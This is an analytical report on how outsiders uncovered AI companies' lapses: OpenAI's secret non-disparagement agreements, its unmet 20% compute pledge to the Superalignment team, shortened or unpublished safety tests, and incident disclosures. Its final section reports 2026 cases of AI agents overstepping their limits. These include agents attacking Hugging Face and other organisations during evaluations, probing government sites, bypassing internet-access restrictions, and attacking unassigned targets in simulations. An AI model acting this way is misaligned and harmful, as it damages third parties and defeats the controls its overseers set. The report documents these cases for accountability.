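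The news had caused a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, according to Piper's sources. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered staff questions about the agreements at a weekly meeting on 22 May, the day of the second article. OpenAI sent a message to its former employees the next day, before anyone had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission or any senator had written to the company about the agreements.

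In a message that CNBC saw, OpenAI acknowledged that the recipient might have been told to sign a release to keep vested units. It said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. OpenAI also removed those terms from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

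This was a much better offer than the one Altman had made five days earlier, because OpenAI was now contacting people itself. Under the earlier offer, a worried former employee had to write to the head of the company they might want to criticise. Piper called the new offer a huge step forward, but also wanted OpenAI to promise that it would never bar anyone from selling equity because they had refused to sign or had criticised the company.

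The release excluded former employees whose clause was "mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) so reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. They were few, but they included some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI had been run.

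Outsiders found it hard to check whether the company had done what it announced. By the start of June, the LessWrong post listed some of the former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. The post expressed a suspicion that the company had not written to everyone, and particular concern about former employees who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations. A person in such a job who cannot criticise a leading developer has a conflict of interest that nobody else would know about.

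The figure of 500 is weak evidence of how many people were bound, because it came from a list of people who had worked at OpenAI, some of whom had never received the agreement or had declined to sign it. The five public confirmations are not much better evidence of how many people OpenAI had released. One former employee said he had wanted to announce his release but noticed that he was still barred from revealing that the agreement had existed, so he asked the company for permission first. At least one of the emails released the recipient from the bans on disparagement and solicitation "but nothing else".

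Piper's conclusion that OpenAI had widely withdrawn the contract is more convincing than the suspicion that it had not. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before OpenAI began releasing people later told her that they had been released, and many others confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 and been left out, apart from those with mutual clauses. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get an email, but OpenAI released them when they asked. Her sources were not a random sample, but they had no obvious shared trait that would have led OpenAI to favour them, and people who had been left out had good reason to contact her.

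It was unclear whether the release was legally valid. The former employee at METR noted that the original agreement required both parties to sign a document making any changes, and OpenAI had only sent an email. The defect probably mattered little in practice, because a company that sued someone after sending such an email would have a difficult case and terrible publicity.

### Why public documents could not show this

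OpenAI had not published these terms anywhere, so outsiders had no earlier version to compare and no changelog entry to question. People who can't get a document usually turn to someone who has read it, but everyone who signed this agreement had agreed not to reveal that it existed. Many current employees did not know about it either, because they would see it only when they left.

The secrecy also distorted the public evidence. When hundreds of people leave a company and few complain, an observer will naturally conclude that most have no serious complaint. The observer could not distinguish a satisfied former employee from one who had signed the agreement, and had no reason to suspect that such agreements existed. Wang and colleagues relied only on what companies published, so they could not have detected this problem. The agreement didn't breach any of the eight White House commitments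 either, so a tracker that only checked whether companies kept their promises would have missed it.

Piper got past this by following one document to the next. She first read a termination contract, which offered vested equity in exchange for silence. She then obtained the second set of papers that OpenAI had sent to the man who resisted, and saw that the company had changed its threat instead of defending the first one. Those papers cited the incorporation documents as the source of the company's authority, so she read them too, and found Altman's signature three times on the last page. Together, the incorporation documents and the papers from several leavers showed that this was standard practice, which a single contract could not have done because it might have been an exception for one difficult departure.

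Vox published the key documents with the article and added three versions of the exit papers the following day. Other people could then argue about particular clauses, as Hilton did, without having to trust Piper's summary. (Vox Media, which owns the site, soon afterwards signed a partnership agreement with OpenAI, which Vox has disclosed in its later coverage.)

The LessWrong post proposed a way to make such agreements visible in future. Some internet companies used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret government order for customer data, so that they could delete the statement if one arrived. Similarly, former employees who were not bound by an agreement could say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more informative. The idea depends on most unbound former employees speaking up, and in this case most did not.

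### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements became public through posts on the forum LessWrong, without a reporter's involvement. On 30 June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that he was confident, from private information he could not share, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements and keep them secret. Within days Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements, and said it had started removing them at the beginning of June, shortly after the Vox articles. He said that people who had signed were free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

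McCandlish denied that Anthropic had ever tied such terms to vested equity. If that is true, it is the most important difference between the two companies, because a person who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost a severance payment but kept everything they had already earned. But the secrecy was similar. McCandlish said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his agreement had explicitly barred him from mentioning it. Anthropic then released him from it.

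There is also less public evidence about Anthropic's agreements. Habryka had no document to show, and outsiders know the terms mainly from what McCandlish and a few former employees wrote. Anthropic quickly admitted that the agreements existed, but readers cannot check the wording the way they could with OpenAI's.

Meta has enforced such an agreement, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its 2026 AI Safety Index. In March 2025 the company went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, over *Careless People*, her memoir of working there. She had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book but did not rule on whether its claims were true. Her publisher, which had not signed the agreement, kept selling the book.

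The memoir is mostly about social media, so the case reveals little about safety at Meta's AI laboratories, but it does show employees there that the company is willing to act on these clauses. The case was also easy for a scorecard to find, because Meta's attempt to silence a former employee made the news. OpenAI had kept far more people silent without taking any of them to arbitration, so a scorecard had nothing to record.

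## Insider accounts of an unmet promise: OpenAI's 20% compute pledge

On 21 May 2024, the day before Piper's second article about OpenAI's exit agreements, Fortune reported that the company had not given its long-term safety researchers the computing power it had promised. Fortune relied on about half a dozen unnamed sources and had no leaked documents. A failure to provide resources leaves no contract to leak, so the best evidence is often testimony from the people who were expecting them.

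### The pledge

AI researchers need computing power, which they call "compute", for almost every experiment, and teams inside a company compete for time on the same specialised chips. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team that would try to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Leike were to lead this Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

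OpenAI stated its pledge twice on that page. At the top, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment and added that it expected many teams to contribute.

The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it did not cover later purchases. Leike told Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that "secured" meant everything the company could already use plus everything it had ordered. Daniel Filan asked about later purchases in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), and Leike answered that it would depend on how things went. He said the team might need much less than the 20%, or might have to ask for more.

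Many people missed the limit. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of "the compute power it has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes purchases up to 2027. Wiblin said in introducing his interview that OpenAI would devote 20% of its computational resources, though he later read out the exact wording and asked Leike about it.

Even with the limit, the pledge was large. Leike told Filan that OpenAI had wanted a number big enough to prove it was serious but not so big that it could no longer train leading models. He thought the pledge was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made.

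### What Fortune's sources said

TechCrunch published a thinner report before Fortune's article, in the week Leike resigned. It quoted one unnamed person from the team, who said OpenAI had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. The technology site OODA Loop relayed this account. A single unnamed source could be mistaken or could be describing an unusually bad month.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) draws on about six sources who knew the team's work. They said that the team received its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that its share never came close to 20% of the July 2023 stock. Researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. According to the sources,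 research vice-president Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

One source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to count the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the source said the compute shortage had prevented more ambitious work.

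The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start.

The sources who say the team never received the promised compute are credible because they would have noticed if it had. The team had about 25 members, so a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute would have transformed their work, and they would not have spent months asking for extra chips. The shortfall was also so large that the sources could agree the team had received nothing like 20% without agreeing on how to measure the share.

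The anonymous sources may well have been bitter, since OpenAI had just disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, and some may have been repeating what colleagues had told them. But they disagreed about the timing, which suggests that they had not coordinated their accounts. Leike had also complained under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The others had good reason to stay anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or the vested equity that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk.

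The insiders' accounts are weaker evidence on matters outside the Superalignment team. A researcher who knew how much compute the team received did not necessarily know how much other teams were using on similar problems, or how much the executives intended to provide in 2026.

### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows why the method of counting matters. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 amounted to 100 units of work, the company used all of it in the following year, and its annual total then tripled every year. The pledge amounts to 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spreads it evenly over four years. The table gives the units for each year, with their share of that year's total in brackets.

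| Illustrative schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Even | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| Front-loaded | 17 (17%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1 (0.04%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| Back-loaded | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |

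The promised amount stays the same while the company grows, so the longer OpenAI waits, the smaller the share of its computing it has to give up. Handing over all 20 units in the first year would take the equivalent of 73 days of its computing. In the fourth year, the same 20 units would take less than three days' worth.

The bottom row treats compute as machines instead of an amount of work. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years, the researchers would have received four times as much compute. The wording of the pledge does not rule out this reading.

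Tripling is an assumption, but a reasonable one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company's spending on computing had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to a projected $50 billion in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, and a dollar generally buys more computing each year as chips improve. Even if OpenAI's compute had only doubled each year, the 20 units would be only 1.3% of the four-year total.

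The example also simplifies the first year. Some of the chips OpenAI counted as "secured" were still on order, so the company may have used fewer than 100 units that year, which would raise every percentage in that column.

### A breach, or a promise not yet due

If the team received 1 unit in its first year, someone who expected an even or front-loaded schedule would say that OpenAI had broken its promise, while someone who expected a back-loaded one would say that it was on time. They could agree on the team's budget and still disagree about the breach, because OpenAI had not published yearly amounts and the four years do not end until July 2027.

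There was a reasonable case for saving most of the pledged compute for the end. Leike told Wiblin that he didn't think any existing alignment method was ready to run at scale. His team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as capable as a human researcher, and then use a great deal of compute to run it. He told Filan that he hoped to have mostly finished building the system after three years.

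But OpenAI doesn't seem to have been holding the compute back for later. A company that meant to deliver most of it in 2027 could still have approved modest requests in 2023, especially when the research those requests would support had to come first. OpenAI then broke up the team that was supposed to build the automated researcher. Responding to Leike's resignation, Altman and Brockman described an approach that, in Kahn's reading, emphasised testing models already in development much more than theoretical work to make future ones safe.

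Late delivery is even harder to defend because OpenAI wanted to solve the problem within the same four years. Compute that arrived in the last few months would have been too late for most of the experiments. By May 2024, OpenAI could still meet the literal terms of the promise, but it had stopped acting as though it intended to keep it in any useful way.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

Two months after Fortune's article, five US senators wrote to OpenAI, citing both the original announcement and Fortune's report (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). In the letter, dated 22 July 2024, they asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

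The senators overstated the promise by leaving out the July 2023 limit, and made it vaguer by asking about AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment.

Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July that the company had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. He said the commitment had always applied to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team", and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) summarised this as a promise of 20% of "its computing resources". Kwon's phrase "had secured" preserved the limit, but a reader who didn't know the original wording could easily overlook it.

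Kwon was right that OpenAI had not promised the compute to one team alone. OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. In 2023, months before the dispute, when he had no reason to make excuses for OpenAI, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team" and that another team with more experience of large-scale work might use much of it. Fortune's evidence about the Superalignment team's budget therefore does not by itself prove how much compute OpenAI devoted to the problem as a whole.

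Kwon's use of "AI safety" is much harder to defend. OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias. Leike told Filan that other teams, probably totaling more than a hundred people, were already working on aligning current models. If those teams' compute counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could have kept much of its promise by continuing its existing work. Leike had told Wiblin that the pledge was a large increase, to well over three times what the company had been investing in alignment.

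Kwon reinterpreted the promise in his answer, which included no figures or schedule. He also did not claim that the Superalignment team had received anything near 20%, although this would have been the simplest way to rebut Fortune's sources if it were true.

### The New Yorker's 1–2%

In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on interviews and internal documents. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it said the team actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

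The 1–2% figure comes from interviews with those four people, and the passage cites no budget document. This is easy to miss because the investigation drew on so many documents. Tech Brew's summary, for instance, opened by mentioning hundreds of pages of internal papers and later gave the figure without saying that it came from interviews. Some of the four may also have spoken to Fortune, so the two groups of sources may include fewer than ten independent witnesses.

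Fortune's sources compared the team's compute with the July 2023 stock, while The New Yorker's compared it with the company's compute, which was growing. In the illustrative example, 1–2% of the first year's total is 1 or 2 units, well below the 5 that an even schedule requires. But if The New Yorker's sources meant spring 2024, when OpenAI might have been using compute at a rate of 250 units a year, 2% would be 5 units a year, which is exactly on schedule. The age of the chips also matters, because 2% of a company's chips can do much less than 2% of its work if they are the slowest ones.

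The New Yorker's reporting on what the executives intended is more damaging than the percentage. When Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this is accurate, a senior executive who helped decide on the team's requests did not believe that OpenAI was saving the compute for later. But this is an account of a private conversation, and she may have meant only that the team could not have so much at once. Leike also told the magazine, on the record, that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because of a promise the company was not keeping.

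### What would settle the matter

OpenAI should have most of the necessary records. A list of the chips it could use or had ordered on 5 July 2023 would show how much compute the 20% amounted to. Its quarterly allocations, in hours on each type of chip, would show how much the Superalignment team received and how much other teams used on the same problem. Somebody, preferably from outside the company, would have to decide which projects counted as superintelligence alignment before adding up the hours. With those figures, an auditor could check both the 1–2% figure and Kwon's claim that OpenAI was upholding its commitment.

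To decide whether OpenAI was already in breach when it disbanded the team, the auditor would also need a schedule from 2023, such as a budget executives approved alongside the announcement. If executives had planned to provide 5 units a year, the allocation records would show whether the team had fallen behind. If they had planned to provide nearly everything in 2027, the promise was not yet due. If they never made a schedule, which would explain why the team never received one, nobody could prove a breach of the literal terms before July 2027.

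OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to tell competitors how many chips it owns. It could still show the records to an auditor in confidence and publish only the percentage of the pledge it had delivered.

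## Reports of shortened safety tests and undisclosed incidents

The Superalignment researchers knew that their computing power had not arrived, but it is harder to establish whether a company has tested a model properly, because two people can agree on what the testers did and still disagree about whether it was enough. In 2024 and 2025, The Washington Post, the Financial Times and Fortune each reported that a leading company had fallen short on safety testing. They described different failings, which headlines and later summaries often conflated.

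### Skipped, shortened or unpublished

A company can release a model without running a safety test, give the testers too little time, or run the test properly and not publish the results. The headline of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, a summary of the Financial Times story, could mean that OpenAI had dropped tests or hurried them. In May 2025 the newsletter Obsolete listed the same story and a late safety report from Google as signs of "corner-cutting and broken promises", although a late report doesn't show that anyone hurried the tests.

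The difference matters because the White House signatories promised tests and reports, but not any particular amount of testing time. A company that skips the tests or withholds the report has probably broken its promise, but one that finishes the tests in a week may have kept it.

Outsiders can use the release date, the company's website and the wording of its promise to check whether it has published its results, but they can't check directly whether it skipped or rushed a test. A system card usually gives results without saying how many days the testers had, and the company may have run tests that the card doesn't mention.

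Even a missing safety report doesn't prove that a company skipped safety tests. When Google released a model without a report in March 2025, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* that "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". Outsiders could confirm that the report was missing, but had to rely on Google's word that it had done any evaluations.

### One week for GPT-4o

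OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that some members of the company's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests of whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, in order to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The tests were OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers finished the tests in a single week despite complaints from employees.

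The Post's three sources stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." William Saunders, a former research engineer, had also described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work at OpenAI in a podcast interview. But Saunders had resigned in February, so he didn't witness what happened that spring.

The best evidence came from a representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously and confirmed that testing had taken one week. He said this was long enough, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI and its critics therefore disagreed only about whether a week was enough.

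Neither the White House commitments nor OpenAI's framework set a minimum testing time. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had run extensive internal and external tests to comply with the commitments. It had also held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

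The representative also said that in April he had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and had human evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback plan makes the party invitations look less reckless, because OpenAI expected to have a version it could launch whatever the results were.

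The plan would have worked only if a week of testing was enough to reveal a problem and someone had time to recognise it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time for its analysis. Still, none of the Post's sources claimed that the tests had missed a danger, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The story is good evidence that OpenAI shortened the tests, but it does not show that OpenAI skipped any or that GPT-4o was unsafe.

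OpenAI published its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, about three months after the launch. The public could therefore already use the model when the Post's story appeared, but OpenAI had not yet released the test results. This delay was a separate shortcoming that outsiders could have noticed without help from a source.

### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time again. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, eight sources told the newspaper that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess new models, with fewer resources, and that testing had become less thorough. GPT-4's testing had lasted six months. One current tester, quoted by City AM, called the new approach "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

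The figures of six months and a few days may not be comparable. Six months seems to cover all the testing of GPT-4, while a few days is the time that particular testers had with a newer model. OpenAI said that it had also automated much of the work, and a company can repeat a test much faster than it can design one. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. These are reasons to doubt that testing had shrunk to a tiny fraction of what it was, but they don't show that the eight people who said it had become worse were wrong.

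The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* treats two narrower allegations in the story as more serious than the loss of time. The first concerns fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data. A tester who fine-tunes a model on biology can get some idea of what a determined criminal might extract from it. OpenAI had committed to special tests for this kind of misuse, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models.

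Outsiders could find some support for this in OpenAI's own publications. In its safety report on the o3-mini model, OpenAI mentioned that the older GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. Readers could see that the result was missing, but the Financial Times needed its sources to establish whether OpenAI had run the test.

The other allegation was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, and then released something slightly different. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Readers could not easily assess either claim, because only the company could compare the checkpoints with the final models. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice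 and documented its methods openly.

Within days OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework that dropped persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, from the categories the company would assess before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Other experts praised the company for publishing the revision and for making its risk categories clearer.

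When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson referred the newsletter to the new framework. This was an odd answer to a report about unfinished tests, since Adler read the framework as dropping the requirement for one of them. OpenAI probably didn't revise the framework in response to the story, because a company would struggle to rewrite such a document in under a week.

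OpenAI released o3, the model at the centre of the story, on 16 April with a safety report, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. In it, the company said that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the test results and found that neither model reached the High threshold in any category. Nobody outside the company could tell whether more time for testing would have changed the results.

Later that month OpenAI had to withdraw updates to GPT-4o that made it agree with almost anything users told it. Obsolete noted that, days before the withdrawal, an employee had boasted that the release was "the quickest we've shipped an update to our main 4o line". The episode makes the testers' worry about speed more credible, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped a test, and the fault was not one of the catastrophic risks in the framework.

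### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, advertising it as better than its competitors on common benchmarks. The newsletter Transformer reported the omission before the end of the month and pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had not replied to the newsletter's request for comment by the time of publication.

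On 9 April, Fortune followed with *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), which compared the omission with three sets of promises Google had made. Google had promised the White House reports only on models beyond the existing frontier, but it had advertised this one as the best, so it would be hard to argue that the promise did not apply. In October 2023 it had accepted a voluntary G7 code that also called for public reports on advanced systems. In Seoul it had promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in them.

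Neither publication needed a confidential source, because the promises were public and reporters could see that the model was available without the report. They could not tell from Google's website whether the company had run the tests, so Fortune asked Google.

Google responded to questions about its safety testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages over five months. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not say whether the British or American government institutes had taken part. Two weeks later the company published a six-page model card. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Google as saying that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". A longer report appeared in late June. In August, after 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter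 of complaint, Google said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. The statement, printed in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), did not give the dates of those tests.

Google's best defence is that it had released only a "preview". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company said it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family became generally available. This is somewhat reasonable, because a company may still be changing a preview and a full report could soon be out of date. The White House text also has no deadline.

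But the commitment applied to public releases, and members of the public were already using the preview, which Google was also making widely available to American college students. On the ordinary meaning of "public release", Google's report was late. If a company can postpone the report by calling a release a preview, people get the information only after they have been exposed to whatever risk the model carries. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would have closed this gap.

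Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the card was "meager" and saw two possible reasons. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or it might have finished and withheld the results until the full launch. Google's later statements fit the second explanation better. There was some reason to doubt those statements, because Wired had reported the week of the launch that Google had a record of rushing product tests and that several reviewers had quit. But Wired's report was about earlier launches, and no insider came forward to say that Google had skipped tests on this model.

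Like Google, OpenAI sometimes published safety documentation late or not at all. It released its research tool Deep Research weeks before the tool's system card, though it gave Transformer some information about the tests on request. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*.

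That explanation may well satisfy the White House commitment, because OpenAI already had stronger models. But Kahn and Nolan observed that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found some risks below the company's limit. Without a report, the public could not tell whether the newer model's risks were still below that limit.

### GPT-4 in India

Several accounts allege that Microsoft tried out GPT-4 on users in India, before OpenAI had released the model, without review or approval by the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the board to examine powerful models before deployment. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and says the companies used them for GPT-4, among other models.

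The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman covered Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India. According to the summary of the investigation in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, Microsoft ran the trial against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gives a similar account in her book about OpenAI, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also testified about the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as Courthouse News reported in *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*.

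Microsoft at first told The New York Times that the trials in India did not involve GPT-4. After The New Yorker's article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that they did, according to Madhyamam. If so, the use of GPT-4 in India is no longer in dispute, but the confirmation does not establish that the joint board had refused the trial or never considered it. That claim still depends on accounts from people from OpenAI.

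It is also unclear which company was more at fault. Campbell treated the episode as a sign that OpenAI did not uphold its safety processes, but if OpenAI had advised against the trial, Microsoft was mainly to blame. Altman's silence at the meeting would then be a failure to inform his directors, which is serious but different from a failure to uphold safety processes. No public promise applied, since the trial preceded the companies' July 2023 commitments to the White House. Microsoft may also have run some safety tests of its own before the trial, even if it skipped the approval.

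In Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, The New Yorker reported much the same and added that Toner had asked for the documentation. The accounts agree, but both may have come from Toner, so the documents she asked for would be better evidence than either account.

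The weakest claim of this kind is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Musk's lawyer contended at the trial that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported an expert witness's view that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert was assuming that the lawyer would prove his facts, so his testimony does not show that the release happened that way.

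| Model | Best-supported finding | What outsiders could check without a source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval | Nothing |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI shortened the tests to a week | The system card came about three months after launch |
| o3 | Some testers had only days | OpenAI published results, but readers could not see how long the tests took |
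| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google published its results late | The model card came three weeks after launch |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI published no separate safety report | OpenAI said so itself |

### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the subject shifted from rushed safety tests to harm that AI systems caused during testing. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that the attackers had probably been its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without constant supervision. The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

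Reporters asked how the attack fitted with OpenAI's promises, though they did not discover it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the models had met the "critical" standard in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Whether the models had met the standard was also open to dispute, because the threshold refers to finding unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was not clear that the flaws in this case were serious enough.

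On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, some of them as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) mentioned a fourth incident, which Anthropic had also disclosed.

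That month, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It further disclosed that an agent in training had bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

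The UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The institute had tested the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, as The Next Web explained in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). On the same day, 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

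| Made public in 2026 | What became public | Who disclosed it first | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Victim |
| 30 July | Break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Company |
| September | Fourth incident involving Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Company |
| September | Probing of US government sites by OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | Company |
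| September | OpenAI agent's evasion of limits on internet access | OpenAI | Company |
| 28 September | Attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | UK AI Security Institute | Government institute |
| 28 September | Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal | Reporter |

The companies made four of the seven disclosures, and a reporter made one. The reporter's disclosure concerned a decision and the test results behind it, so the press was not the first to report any of the five real incidents in this group. Reporters had played a much larger part in the disputes over testing and exit agreements.

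The kind of evidence probably explains much of the difference. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation, it can leave traces in the victim's systems and the developer's records, which reporters normally can't access. The victim may also go public, which gives the developer a reason to speak first. A hurried safety test has no outside victim to report it. If the company stays silent, the public will hear about it only from an insider, who will often go to a reporter.

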